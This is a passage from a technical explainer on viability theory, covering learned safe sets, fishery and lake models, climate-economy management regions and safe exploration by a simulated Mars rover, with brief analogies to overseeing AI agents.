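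The simulations also have to include the agent's worst permitted behaviour, whereas Lin and Bansal's theorem covers a system with a single controller.

A grid computation can turn a learned set into a proven one, at least for the discretized system. Tonkens and colleagues start from the learned values and apply the Hamilton–Jacobi update only to grid points near the set's edge, then to the neighbours of any point whose value fell, repeating until no value changes. If the process ends, the result is the largest viable subset of the learned set. This method was 10 to 100 times faster than recomputing the whole grid.

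Another method passes a whole set of states through a neural network and calculates bounds on every possible output. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for a 16-variable model of a quadcopter that carries a hanging load through a gate. One network compresses the state to eight numbers, which are the inputs to barrier functions that test for safety. Checking every state compatible with the sensor error gave five safe passages out of five. Checking only the best estimate of the state gave one, and adding a fixed safety margin gave two. In 4.1% of the checks, the best estimate passed but the full set didn't.

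Wu and colleagues report better test results for the drone but no formal safety certificate, because the compressed model predicts the drone's motion too poorly. The bounds on the network's output are rigorous, but the model's largest prediction error, 2.46, makes the margin in the safety theorem negative for all three barrier functions.

| Method | Variables in the example | Does the set lie inside the true one? | Main limitation |
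|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 4, of which 2 change | Only in the inner version, if the learned boundary passes its checks | Training points still come from a grid |
| Random rays | 12 | Yes, for the chosen time horizon | Linear dynamics and convex limits |
| Sum of squares (Korda and colleagues) | – | No, it contains the true set | Polynomial dynamics and limits |
| Barrier function | 2 (the car) | Yes, if the condition holds throughout the set | Someone has to find the function |
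| DeepReach | 10 | Unknown | No error bound for a given trained network |
| Learned set with sampling | 9 | Mostly, with a stated confidence | Doesn't identify the unsafe states |
| Local repair on a grid | 6 | Yes, for the grid's version of the system | No proof between grid points |
| Compressed state with set checks | 16 | Unknown | Prediction error too large for a certificate |

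## What have viability kernels shown about fisheries?

Briton, Macher and colleagues report in *Providing Integrated Total Catch Advice for the Management of Mixed Fisheries* (2019) that nearly half of the applications of viability theory since the early 1990s have been to fisheries. Many fishery models have only one or two variables, so researchers can work out the kernel exactly, without a large grid or a neural network. They still have to estimate how fast the fish will breed and decide what counts as acceptable.

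### A lawful stock that can't last

Suppose that a stock of B tonnes of fish, if nobody fishes it, grows by

0.4B(1 − B/1000)

tonnes a year. A small stock grows slowly because it has few parents, and a stock near 1,000 tonnes grows slowly because food runs short. Growth peaks at 100 tonnes a year, when the stock is 500 tonnes. The law requires a stock of at least 100 tonnes, and the fleet needs to catch at least 75 tonnes a year to stay in business. The constraint set includes both limits, and the control is the size of the catch.

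Growth covers the minimum catch of 75 tonnes a year only while the stock is between 250 and 750 tonnes. If the fleet takes 75 tonnes a year from a larger stock, the stock shrinks to 750 tonnes and stays there. A stock below 250 tonnes shrinks even at the minimum catch. The viability kernel therefore contains every stock of 250 tonnes or more.

A stock of 200 tonnes is twice the legal minimum, but it grows by only 64 tonnes a year while the fleet takes 75, and the gap widens as the stock shrinks. The stock reaches the minimum after about 4.7 years, and until then an inspector would find nothing wrong. If fishing stops at once, the stock recovers to 250 tonnes in just under nine months. If fishing continues until the stock is down to 100 tonnes, the closure has to last about 2.7 years. Both closures break the catch constraint, so neither stock size is in the kernel.

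The boundary depends on how much the fleet needs:

| Required catch (tonnes a year) | Smallest viable stock (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 36 | 100 |
| 64 | 200 |
| 75 | 250 |
| 96 | 400 |
| 100 | 500 |
| 101 | none |

The legal floor of 100 tonnes is high enough only if the fleet needs no more than 36 tonnes a year. If the fleet needs more than 100 tonnes a year, the kernel is empty, because the stock never grows that fast. Fisheries scientists call this limit the *maximum sustainable yield*. Exceeding it slightly can go unnoticed for a long time. If a fleet took 101 tonnes a year from a full stock of 1,000 tonnes, the stock would take about 146 years to fall to the legal floor.

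### Limits on boats as well as fish

The fleet in this example can change its catch overnight. Béné, Doyen and Gabay (2000), in *A viability analysis for a bio-economic model*, studied a fleet that can grow or shrink only gradually. Their stock x follows the same kind of growth law, and a fishing effort of e boats catches qex tonnes a year, where q is the share of the stock that one boat catches. The state is now the pair (x, e), and the control is the rate at which e changes. The stock must stay above a minimum, the fleet can't exceed a maximum size, and the fishery must never make a loss:

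pqex − ce − C ≥ 0.

Here p is the price of fish, c the yearly cost of running a boat and C the fleet's fixed costs. Béné and colleagues contrast this with maximizing total profit over time, which may require closing the fishery for a while, or even fishing the stock to extinction if it grows more slowly than the discount rate.

Their results are formulas, which we can try out on the 1,000-tonne stock with invented prices. Each boat catches 1% of the stock a year and costs €20,000 to run, fish sells for €10,000 a tonne, and fixed costs are €480,000. There are three cases:

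- If the fleet can never exceed 24 boats, every profitable state can stay profitable, as long as a very small fleet can add boats quickly enough. At 400 tonnes, 24 boats catch 96 tonnes, which is exactly what the stock grows, and they break even.
- If the fleet can be larger, some profitable states are doomed. With 36 boats and a stock of 450 tonnes, the fleet makes a profit of €420,000, but the stock is shrinking by 63 tonnes a year. If at most four boats a year can leave, the fleet will make a loss within three years. To avoid this, the boats have to start leaving while the stock is still at about 496 tonnes or more.
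- If the growth rate is below 0.3 instead of 0.4, the kernel is empty whatever the size of the fleet.

The cap on boats resembles an agent's permitted scope, and the regulator resembles an overseer that can withdraw permissions only slowly. The regulator never has to remove a boat under a cap of 24, but under a cap of 36 it may have to start removing boats while the fleet is making good money.

Béné and colleagues also calculated the shortest time that a fishery outside the kernel must spend making losses. They call overexploitation reversible if this time is finite, and irreversible if the stock will fall below its minimum whatever anyone does. A fleet that changes nothing until its first loss may already be in the irreversible zone.

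### Is it enough to watch the spawning stock?

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) gives European governments scientific advice on catches. Under its precautionary approach, a stock's *spawning-stock biomass*, the total weight of the fish old enough to breed, should stay above a limit. Fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing removes fish, should stay below another. *Is a management framework based on spawning-stock biomass indicators sustainable?* (De Lara, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) tests whether a stock that meets the biomass limit this year can always meet it next year. In viability theory, this is a test of whether the set of stocks above the limit is viable. The paper's model counts the fish of each age.

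Anchovies in the Bay of Biscay breed at the age of one and rarely live past three. The lower limit for their spawning stock was 21,000 tonnes. In the worst case, every adult dies after spawning, and the new one-year-olds have to make up the whole spawning stock. A one-year-old weighs 16 grams, so it takes about 1,312 million of them to reach 21,000 tonnes. The average number of new fish from 1987 to 2004 was 14,016 million, more than ten times as many, which would be enough to keep the stock above the limit. In 2004, however, there were only 696 million, which weigh about 11,100 tonnes, too little to meet the limit.

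The result also depends on how the model relates the number of new fish to the size of the spawning stock. The calculation above assumes that stock size has no effect. If the number of new fish is instead proportional to the spawning stock, and eggs survive at their average rate, the new fish replace only 84% of their parents' weight, so no limit is high enough. A third formula, in which very large stocks produce few young, also fails the test. De Lara and colleagues discount the third result because it depends on unrealistically large stocks.

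For northern hake, a longer-lived predator, the limit fails under any of these assumptions. Hake don't breed in their first year, so young fish add nothing to the spawning stock when they join the population. A population made up mainly of old fish can be above the limit of 100,000 tonnes one year and below it the next, even if all fishing stops. Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem. De Lara and colleagues conclude that managers need to watch more than the spawning stock, not that hake can't be fished sustainably.

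The spawning stock is an *abstraction*, a short list of facts that stands in for the full state in a calculation. Here the only item on the list is the total weight of the spawning fish. Two hake populations with the same spawning weight can develop differently because their fish differ in age, just as two databases with equally good performance figures can differ in whether they have a backup.

### Predator and prey

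Limits for different species can also affect each other. De Lara, Ocaña and colleagues (2011), in *Ecosystem Viable Yields*, calculated how much anchovy and hake Peru's fleets could be sure of catching every year while both stocks stayed above a minimum. The minimum was 7 million tonnes for anchovies and 200,000 tonnes for hake, which eat anchovies. In their model, the stocks change from one year to the next as follows, where y is the anchovy stock and z the hake stock:

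next y = y(2.25 − ay − bz) − anchovy catch

next z = z(0.945 + cy) − hake catch.

The constants a, b and c describe crowding among anchovies, how many anchovies the hake eat, and how much the hake gain from eating them. When both stocks are at their minimum, the anchovies multiply by about 1.77 in a year and the hake by about 1.28. The fleet can catch whatever exceeds the minimum, which is 5,399,000 tonnes of anchovy and 56,800 tonnes of hake. De Lara and colleagues prove that, if the model is right, some way of adjusting catches each year from the stocks of 1971 would have provided at least these amounts every year forever.

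When the hake stock is at its minimum, it reduces the next year's anchovy stock by about 1.7 million tonnes. If managers doubled that minimum, the guaranteed anchovy catch would fall to about 3.7 million tonnes, provided the hake stock was already above the new level. Managers therefore can't choose a safe catch for one species without knowing the minimum for the other. The proof assumes that managers can control the catch of each species separately, so it doesn't apply if one net takes both.

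The model's results are close to Peru's official quotas for 2006, which were 4,250,000 tonnes of anchovy and 55,000 tonnes of hake. This is weak support for the model, because De Lara and colleagues fitted it to only 11 years of data, from 1971 to 1981. They chose that period partly because no strong El Niño, the warming of the Pacific that disrupts anchovy stocks, occurred in the middle of it. They call their results "crisis limits" rather than targets, and they don't propose them as quotas because the ecosystem has changed. The fleets' catches in 1971 were very high, and both stocks spent fourteen years well below the minimum.

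Other models give a ceiling on sustainable catches that doesn't depend on the current stock, like the 100 tonnes a year in the first example. *Viable harvest of monotone bioeconomic models* (2009) derives such ceilings for two species. The data for Chilean sea bass exceeded its ceiling, while those for alfonsino, a deep-sea fish, stayed below its ceiling.

### Stochastic viability

Between 2002 and 2004, the number of young anchovies in the Bay of Biscay fell from 3,964 million to 696 million. When nature varies this much, there may be no policy that is certain to meet every constraint. *Stochastic viability* instead requires a high enough probability of meeting all of them throughout a chosen period:

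P(every constraint holds at every step from t₀ to T) ≥ β.

Here t₀ and T are the start and end of the period, and β is a required level such as 90% or 99%. A state is viable at level β if some policy starting from that state achieves β.

The probability is that of meeting every constraint in every year, so it can be much lower than the probability for a single year. If a fishery has a 2% chance of breaking a limit each year, independently of other years, its chance of getting through 20 years is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Over an endless period the chance would be zero, so the definition uses a fixed end date instead of the ordinary kernel's "forever".

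Doyen, Béné and colleagues (2017), in *Ecoviability for ecosystem-based fisheries management*, compared three policies in models of four fisheries. One keeps fishing effort as it is, one maximizes expected profit, with later profits discounted, and one maximizes the probability of meeting every constraint. The table describes this last policy, which they call ecoviability, and compares it with unchanged fishing:

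| Fishery | Model | Constraints | Change in fishing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay of Biscay | Hake, sole and Norway lobster by age, 16 fleets | Spawning stocks, a profit for each fleet | Fewer vessels, especially trawlers | Much better odds of profit, no loss of expected value |
| Northern Australia | Three prawn species by size, and one that varies at random | Spawning stocks and profit at least half their 2010 levels, a cap on sea snakes caught | Fewer vessels | Little gain in safety, lower expected value |
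| French Guiana | 13 species and one combined group, four fleets | Biodiversity, food supply, a profit for each fleet | More fishing | Better odds of profit, higher expected value |
| Solomon Islands | Eight groups of fish, three fleets | Biodiversity, food supply, profit | More tuna fishing, less for sea cucumbers and reef fish | Largest gain in safety, higher expected value |

The ecoviability policy is designed to have the highest probability of staying safe, so the fact that it does isn't evidence in its favour. The more useful finding is that it earned less on average than the profit-maximizing policy in all four fisheries. The Australian fishery was already close to 100% safe under unchanged fishing, so it gave up profit for very little extra safety.

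Some of the probabilities for the Bay of Biscay and Australia may be too low because the models keep the number of vessels fixed for the whole period, whereas real managers could adjust it after a bad year. For the Solomon Islands, Doyen and colleagues list only one simulation run, compared with 1,000 for the Bay of Biscay, so any probability calculated from it can only be 0 or 1.

In the two small-scale fisheries, even the safest policy works for only about 25 years in French Guiana and 35 in the Solomon Islands, because the required food supply rises with the population and eventually exceeds what the fish can provide. Similarly, the kernel in the first example becomes empty above 100 tonnes a year.

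### Choosing two quotas together

Regulators in the Bay of Biscay mostly limit catches rather than effort, and they set a quota for each species, but one net often takes several species. A crew that has used up its quota for sole can stop fishing and lose the rest of its hake quota, or keep fishing and throw the sole away. Briton and colleagues looked for pairs of hake and sole quotas that would spare crews this choice and also keep the stocks and the fleet viable.

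They modelled 710 French vessels in 44 groups. They simulated 400 pairs of target fishing rates over ten years, with 200 runs per pair to allow for random numbers of young fish. An acceptable pair had to meet these conditions:

- The fleet can catch at least 95% of both quotas.
- The spawning stocks of hake, sole, sea bass and Norway lobster all stay above their limits in at least 95% of runs.
- Each group of vessels covers its running costs, earns enough over ten years to replace its boats, and pays full-time crew at least €25,246 a year. A group passes each of these economic tests if it succeeds in at least 80% of runs.

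No pair of fishing mortality rates for hake and sole met every condition for all 44 groups. The best pairs allowed every group to cover its costs and pay its crew, and 42 groups to replace their boats, compared with 41 in 2016. In these pairs, the rate was 0.31 for hake and between 0.48 and 0.52 for sole, higher than the rates that would give maximum sustainable yield, which are 0.28 for hake and 0.33 for sole. As fishing increased, the first stock to come under threat was Norway lobster, which neither quota covers.

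The remaining conflict was between owners and crews. Heavier fishing helped owners replace their boats, but beyond a certain point it reduced the catch per hour, which lowered the crews' pay. The recommended policy was worth €26.9 million over ten years, compared with €24.2 million for fishing each species at its maximum sustainable yield. The most profitable policy was worth €28.6 million but put the stocks at too much risk.

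The 80% test applies to each group separately, so even if 42 groups pass, the chance that all 42 remain viable in the same run may be well below 80%. Doyen and colleagues' definition is stricter in this respect because it requires every constraint to hold at once.

### From models to management

None of these studies reports that an authority has used a computed kernel to set a quota. In 2017, Doyen and colleagues wrote that no ecoviability policy was in place in any of the four fisheries they studied, although work with local stakeholders had begun in French Guiana. Managers in the Bay of Biscay were already weighing economic and social limits against the maximum sustainable yield, but they had not adopted the full method. Briton and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept, not as advice for the fishery.

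One obstacle is that somebody has to choose the thresholds. *Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries* argues that data can't settle this choice, because it involves value judgements, but that the method can test whether some policy can meet all the chosen thresholds. Briton and colleagues add that fishers, consumers, managers and others with a stake in the fishery should choose the thresholds together.

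The choice of minimums can decide the result. In the French Guiana model, the minimum for biodiversity is the lowest level that would occur if fishing continued unchanged, so unchanged fishing passes that test almost by definition. In the Bay of Biscay, Briton and colleagues set the minimum wage at the average for French seamen, which they acknowledge is stricter than current practice. They suggest that some quotas might satisfy every group if this minimum were more realistic.

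Errors in the model are harder to deal with, because stochastic viability covers only the randomness the modeller has included. Ecologists have long criticized simple predator–prey equations like those in the Peruvian study. De Lara and colleagues reply that theirs is an "action" model, meant to capture what matters for a decision and not to describe the whole ecosystem. This is a reasonable defence of keeping a model small, but it doesn't show that the guaranteed catches are right.

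Fishers also respond to rules, but Briton and colleagues' model doesn't let them change how they divide their time between types of fishing. Briton and colleagues expect that more quotas would prove viable if it did. Climate change could also alter the fishery's dynamics. Lagarde, Ahad-Cissé and colleagues compared policies for the Bay of Biscay under two climate scenarios and found that unchanged fishing led to a major decline in sole. Maximizing the combined profit from all species was better for both the fish and the fleets, but climate change altered the benefits, and fleets that caught a wider range of species coped better.

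Designing for the worst year on record doesn't remove the problem either. As of 2002, the record low for young anchovies in the Bay of Biscay was 3,964 million, three times the number needed to meet the spawning-stock limit. A manager who had tested the limit against that record low would have approved it, but it failed two years later.

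## How does ecology measure the cost of getting back?

A fishery outside its viability kernel may still recover. In the earlier example, some overfished stocks could recover after a closure of months, while others needed years. The kernel excludes them all, so it doesn't show which are worse off. Ecologists call a system's ability to recover from a shock *resilience*, and *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (Martin, 2004) defines it by the cost of getting back into the kernel.

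Before Martin's work, ecologists often measured resilience by how fast a system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. That can mislead after a large shock, and many such measures assume that managers always respond in the same way. Martin instead considers every action the managers could take and measures resilience by the lowest cost of restoring the system.

### A clear lake and a murky one

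Rain washes phosphorus from fertilizer and manure into lakes, where it feeds algae. Too much of it turns a clear lake murky and sometimes toxic, which ecologists call *eutrophication*. The lake can then stay murky for a long time, because its sediment releases phosphorus back into the water. With the parameter values that Martin uses, the phosphorus P in the water changes at the rate

P′ = L − bP + P⁸/(1 + P⁸).

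L is the amount that arrives from farms each year, and bP is the amount the lake loses. The last term is the amount the sediment adds, which rises from 0.004 at P = 0.5 to 0.5 at P = 1.

The loss rate b determines whether the damage is reversible. In a "fast" lake with b = 0.8, clear water turns murky if inputs stay above about 0.51 and clears again only if they fall below about 0.14. In a "slow" lake with b = 0.4, the water turns murky at inputs of about 0.23 and, once settled in that state, stays murky even if all inputs stop.

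To protect the lake, the constraint set requires phosphorus (P) to stay at or below 0.5. Inputs (L) must stay between 0.1, the least the farmers need to make a profit, and 1, the legal maximum. The authority can change inputs by at most 0.1 a year, so the state is the pair (L, P).

In the fast lake, inputs of just under 0.4 can continue forever. Inputs of 0.5 would eventually push phosphorus over the limit, but the authority can prevent this if it starts cutting inputs before P passes about 0.43. At P = 0.48 the water is still clear, but even with the fastest possible cuts, the lake will spend about 1.4 years above the limit.

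An authority that can cut inputs faster has a larger kernel, but no authority can meet incompatible limits. In the slow lake, the farmers' minimum inputs alone bring phosphorus to 0.25, so the kernel is empty if the phosphorus limit is below 0.25.

### The price of a shock

Martin requires any measure of cost to be zero for a course that never leaves the constraint set, and infinite for one that is still outside it at the end of a chosen period, here 50 years. The simplest such measure is the time phosphorus spends above its limit, provided the farmers never make a loss.

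Let c(y) be the lowest cost of any course that starts at y, and let D(x) be the set of states to which a shock could move the system from x. Then

resilience of x = 1 / (the largest c(y) for any y in D(x)).

Suppose the fast lake has inputs of 0.5 and phosphorus of 0.4. A flood that adds at most 0.02 to the phosphorus leaves the lake in the kernel, so the cost is zero and the resilience is infinite. A flood that adds at most 0.08 could raise the phosphorus to 0.48, where the cost is 1.4 years, so the resilience is about 0.7 per year. The definition uses the worst shock in the set, so the resilience depends on how large a shock the authority anticipates.

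The next table applies the equation to larger shocks, with inputs already at their minimum of 0.1:

| Phosphorus after the shock | Time above the limit, fast lake | Time above the limit, slow lake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 0.8 | 0.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 0.87 | 1.0 years | 6.3 years |
| 0.88 | 1.0 years | forever |
| 1.5 | 8.4 years | forever |

The slow lake has a tipping point at about 0.871, below which it loses phosphorus faster than the farms and sediment supply it. Above that point phosphorus keeps rising, so the cost is infinite and the lake has zero resilience to a shock that pushes it there. The cost climbs steeply just before the tipping point, but a manager who had seen the lake recover from 0.8 in 2.6 years would have little reason to expect that it would never recover from 0.88 with the same inputs.

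The slow lake can still recover from 0.88 if the farmers accept a loss. Martin's second measure adds the time in murky water to the farmers' losses, each with its own weight. Under this measure, the best policy is to cut inputs below 0.1 for a while and raise them again once the lake is recovering. The cut is deeper when time in murky water has more weight. Above about 0.94, the slow lake stays murky even with no inputs. Between the tipping point and that level, recovery depends on how much people will give up and how soon they act.

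The states with finite cost form a kind of capture basin whose target is the viability kernel. This basin is more permissive than the recoverable region because the system is allowed to leave the constraint set on its way to the kernel. *Viability theory to formalize resilience and vulnerability* calls the set of states that can keep or regain the desired property the *resilience basin*. A system in this basin can still be *vulnerable*, because it may do harm before it recovers. For example, a hospital's records system is resilient if an overseer can restore the records within a day, but a patient may need them sooner.

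Martin acknowledges that the lake model is very simple and that its parameters are hard to estimate. The model also leaves out the slow build-up of phosphorus in the sediment, which matters over long periods. *Lake eutrophication*, a later study, adds sediment phosphorus as a third variable and allows for uncertainty in some parameters.

### When the way back is uncertain

The 2004 definition assumes one sudden shock followed by a predictable recovery, but a wet year can bring more phosphorus while the lake is still recovering. *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* (Rougé, Mathias and Deffuant, 2013) therefore replaces the kernel with a set of *robust* states, from which the system has a high probability of staying within its limits for a long time. It defines the probability of resilience as the highest probability that any policy can achieve of reaching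 a robust state within a chosen time.

A program can calculate this probability backwards. Let pₙ(x) be the best chance of reaching a robust state from x within n steps. It is 1 if x is already robust. For any other state, p₀(x) = 0 and

pₙ₊₁(x) = max over actions of the expected value of pₙ(next state).

The calculation also gives the best action in each state, which makes it possible to work out how long recovery is likely to take. The average recovery time can be a poor guide. If a damaged lake has a 50% chance of recovering each year, the average wait is two years, but an authority that wants to be 99% sure of recovery must allow seven years. Rougé (2013), in *Resilience and vulnerability in the framework of viability theory*, computed both the average and the 99th percentile of the return time for a lake.

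Rougé puts ordinary variation into the model and treats extreme or surprising events separately, as shocks the system has to recover from. Some events, such as the anchovy collapse of 2004, could count as either.

Martin also suggested treating continuing disturbances as an opponent's moves and measuring the highest cost the opponent could impose. The guaranteed kernel is based on this approach. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2023) applies guaranteed viability to a lake that several groups use for different purposes.

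### Which states can be left alone?

Every state in the kernel has a cost of zero, even if someone has to keep working to hold the system there. Martin leaves out that work because it falls to the authority. For example, the fast lake can have phosphorus at 0.3 with different inputs. With inputs of 0.3, phosphorus levels off below 0.4, and the authority never has to act. With inputs of 0.5, the authority has about seven months before it must start cutting them. Both states have a cost of zero, but only the first would survive the authority's closure.

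The classification by Heitzig and colleagues, illustrated earlier by the boat on the river, separates these cases. It distinguishes the *default dynamics*, what happens if nobody intervenes, from the options that management adds. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2017) defines the classification's regions using viability kernels and capture basins. X is the set of all states, K is the set of acceptable states, and S is a target set. Viab₀(K) is the viability kernel when nobody intervenes, and Viab(K) is the usual kernel, which allows for management. Capt(X, S) contains the states from which management can reach S by any route, and Capt(K, S) contains those from which it can reach S without leaving K.

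| Region | Definition | What it takes to stay acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter (S) | Viab₀(K) | Nothing |
| Glade | Capt(K, S), except S itself | Management until the system reaches a shelter |
| Lake | In both Viab(K) and Capt(X, S), but not in Capt(K, S) | Management forever |
| Backwater | In Viab(K), but not in Capt(X, S) | Management forever |
| Trench | Not in Capt(X, K) | Impossible, and the system can never become acceptable again |

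A "lake" here is a type of state, not a body of water. In a lake, unlike in a backwater, managers can eventually stop managing if they first pass through unacceptable states to reach a shelter. In some lakes they can put this off indefinitely. In others, which Kittel and colleagues call time-limited, the route to the shelter will close, and managers who wait too long end up in a backwater.

The classification also covers systems that can't remain acceptable. In an *eddy*, managers can return the system to acceptable states again and again but can never keep it there. In an *abyss*, they can do so only a limited number of times before the system falls into a trench. In the database team's example, state 4, where the service needs daily repairs and has no backup, is a backwater. States 5 and 6 are in an abyss, and the outage is a trench.

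For an AI agent, the overseer does the management. In the backup example, home is recoverable whether the agent has no tools or has both tools and is checked after every call, but only the agent with no tools can be left alone. A deployer who knows only that both situations are recoverable can't tell how much depends on the overseer. Before a planned absence, the overseer should bring the system home and narrow the agent's scope until no intervention is needed.

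### A model of the climate and the economy

Kittel and colleagues tried their definitions on a model of the world with three variables. A is the carbon in the atmosphere above its pre-industrial level, in billions of tonnes. Y is yearly economic output. The third variable is the world's accumulated knowledge of renewable energy, which grows as people use such energy and fades over about 50 years. The first two change at the rates

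A′ = emissions − A/50

Y′ = (0.03 − 0.0000857A)Y.

Output therefore grows by 3% a year before climate damage, and stops growing when A reaches 350. Energy use rises in proportion to output, and greater knowledge of renewables lowers the share that comes from fossil fuels.

A state is acceptable if A is below 345 (450 parts per million of carbon dioxide) and output is at least $40 trillion, its level in 2000. Managers can halve the basic growth rate to 1.5%, halve the cost of renewable energy relative to fossil fuels, or do both.

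In the shelter, people know enough about renewable energy to make it cheap, so fossil fuel use dies out without further policy and the economy keeps growing. In the backwater, the economy still runs on fossil fuels. With no policy, it settles at A = 350, just over the carbon limit, with output of $48.4 trillion. With the low-growth policy always on, it settles at A = 175, but output is only $24.2 trillion. A basic growth rate of 2.7% would give A = 315 and output of about $43.6 trillion, which meets both the carbon and output limits. Managers can get the same result by switching the low-growth policy on and off, but they have to keep doing so indefinitely.

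The model represents the present with A = 240, output of $70 trillion and little knowledge of renewables. With no policy, carbon passes the limit after about 22 years. Kittel and colleagues place this starting state in a time-limited lake. Humanity could accept low growth and keep managing forever, or push renewables and reach the shelter after a period above the carbon limit.

Kittel and colleagues point out that this result depends on the resolution of their grid, and that another analysis of the same model, using reinforcement learning, puts the present in a glade. In that case, no period above the limit would be necessary. Their grid also misplaces the point at which the backwater disappears, putting it at about 2.8% when it should disappear if the low-growth policy can't bring basic growth below about 2.95%. The model shows that the dilemma can arise, but it is too simple, and the calculation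 too coarse, to show whether the world is in it.

### Moving the limits

A finer grid wouldn't remove another difficulty, which is that the regions depend on where someone draws the limits. Heitzig and colleagues use a model of Easter Island, where x people live off a forest of size y:

x′ = −0.15x + 4hxy

y′ = 0.04y(1 − y/6000) − hxy.

With an ordinary harvest rate of h = 0.000008, the island settles at about 1,094 people and a forest of 4,688. This isn't acceptable, because the limits require at least 1,200 people and a forest of at least 2,000. If managers raise the harvest rate by 70%, the island settles at about 1,590 people and a forest of 2,757. That meets both limits, but only while the extra harvesting continues, so the island is in a backwater. If the minimum were 1,000 people, the same people and forest could settle at an acceptable level without management, so the island would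 have a shelter.

Another model by Heitzig and colleagues has two types of plant competing for land. Under ordinary harvesting, the less productive type settles at 52% cover and the other at 79%. If the minimum acceptable cover is 65%, land with the less productive type is in a lake, where managers can either restrict harvesting forever or switch to the more productive type and accept less than 65% cover during the change. Lowering the minimum to 45% turns this lake into a second shelter.

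The climate model is just as sensitive. Its fossil-fuel economy settles only slightly above the carbon limit, so raising the limit from 450 to about 455 parts per million would create a shelter there. The 450 limit is the upper end of a range that starts at 350. With a limit of 350, the present state, at 400 parts per million, would already be unacceptable and couldn't be in a lake or a glade. Anyone using these regions to make a decision should therefore repeat the calculation with several plausible limits and check whether the answer changes.

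## How can a permitted region be enlarged when its limits are unknown?

The lake and climate calculations started from limits specified in advance, so a computer could check any state against them. A rover on unmapped ground has no such limits to check against, and because it can measure the ground only where it stands, it may get stuck when it measures a dangerous spot. Several research groups have therefore designed methods that start from a small region known to be safe, take measurements inside it, and use them to predict which neighbouring states are safe to add.

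### Three tests for a new state

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) describes an algorithm of this kind, SafeMDP. An explorer moves between finitely many states and knows where each move leads. Each state s has a safety value r(s), such as the firmness of the ground, which must be at least h. The explorer doesn't know r in advance and gets only noisy readings of it at the states it visits.

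Suppose the explorer has already accepted a set S of states. It may add a state s only if s passes three tests:

- *Predicted safe*: some state s′ in S satisfies r(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h. Here d is the distance between the two states, L is the most that r can change per unit of distance, and ε allows for error in the readings.
- *Reachable*: one move from some state in S leads to s.
- *Returnable*: some sequence of moves leads from s back into S, and every state on the way is predicted safe.

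Each test corresponds to an operator, a rule that turns one set of states into another. The returnability operator works like the adding procedure for a capture basin, with S as the target and the predicted-safe states as the constraint set. SafeMDP keeps the states that pass all three tests, then repeats the tests with the larger S.

Since the explorer doesn't know r(s′) exactly, SafeMDP uses a cautious lower bound in place of r(s′) − ε. The bound comes from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives every state a best estimate μ and an uncertainty σ, based on the readings so far and on how closely nearby states tend to resemble each other. The true value should lie between

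l = μ − √β·σ and u = μ + √β·σ,

where a larger β makes the explorer more cautious. For example, suppose that h = 0, β = 2, and before any reading every state has an estimate of 0 and an uncertainty of 1. The explorer then takes an exact reading of r = 1. A nearby state whose value has a correlation of 0.9 with the measured one now has μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.44, so l = 0.28, which is above the threshold. A state with a correlation of 0.5 has l = −0.72, so the explorer can't yet count on it. SafeMDP keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so it never has to drop a state it has accepted.

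### A cell below a ledge

For example, a rover might have a map with five cells. A, B and C form a row, with D directly below B and E directly below C. The rover can drive both ways along each row and on a ramp between C and E. It can also drop down a ledge from B to D, but it can't climb back up. Firmness must be at least 2, and it changes by at most 1 between adjacent cells. The rover has accepted A and B, and its reading at B puts the firmness there at 3 or more.

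| Latest reading | Cell | Predicted firmness | One move away? | Safe way back? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | C | at least 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | D | at least 2 | yes, down the ledge | no | no |
| B | E | at least 1 | no | yes, through C | no |
| C | D | at least 2 | yes, down the ledge | yes, through E and C | yes |
| C | E | at least 2 | yes | yes | yes |

After the reading at B, cell D is firm enough and one move away, but SafeMDP rejects it because the only way out leads through E, which might be too soft. Like the car at 60 m, a rover in D would be undamaged but perhaps unable to get home. The rover then drives to C and gets a lower bound of 3 there as well, which is enough for SafeMDP to accept E. That opens a way back from D, so D becomes acceptable too, without any new information about D itself. Without the ramp, SafeMDP would never accept D.

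The rover goes to C because a good reading there could enlarge the region. Suppose that, before it takes a reading at A or C, the firmness of either could be as high as 4. If the rover read 4 at C, it could predict a firmness of at least 3 at E, but the same reading at A, three cells from E, would let it predict only at least 1. Turchetta and colleagues call states like C *expanders*. The explorer picks the expander with the widest gap between l and u and takes the shortest safe path to it. It stops when no expander with a gap wider than ε remains.

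### What the explorer is certain to find

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the explorer never enters a state whose safety value is below h. The proof follows the region as it grows. If every bound is right and s′ is safe, then a new state s has

h ≤ l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≤ r(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≤ r(s),

so s is safe too. Each accepted state also has a safe path to the set from one round earlier. Joining these paths gives a way back to the start.

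The theorem also shows that after finitely many readings, the explorer has accepted every state that repeated use of the three tests would add if it knew r to within ε. The region can still leave out safe ground, such as a firm plateau beyond a strip of soft ground that the explorer can't cross.

The number of readings needed is at most the smallest t for which

t/(β_t·γ_t) ≥ C·N/ε².

N is the number of states in the largest region that the explorer could accept with perfect knowledge, γ_t is the most information about r that t readings can provide, and C depends on the noise. The proof requires β_t = 2B + 300·γ_t·log³(t/δ), where B limits how irregular r can be. With δ = 5%, β is more than 8,000 times γ at the first reading, which would make the explorer extremely cautious.

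### A simulated rover on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tried SafeMDP on a height map of a piece of Mars, 120 m by 70 m, divided into one-metre cells. Their simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and they set the limit at 25° for caution. It could drive down slopes that it couldn't climb, so a crater in one corner acted like the ledge on the small map. They compared five ways of exploring, each for 525 readings or until the rover first attempted an unsafe move:

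| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| SafeMDP without expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| No returnability test | Soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety test | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
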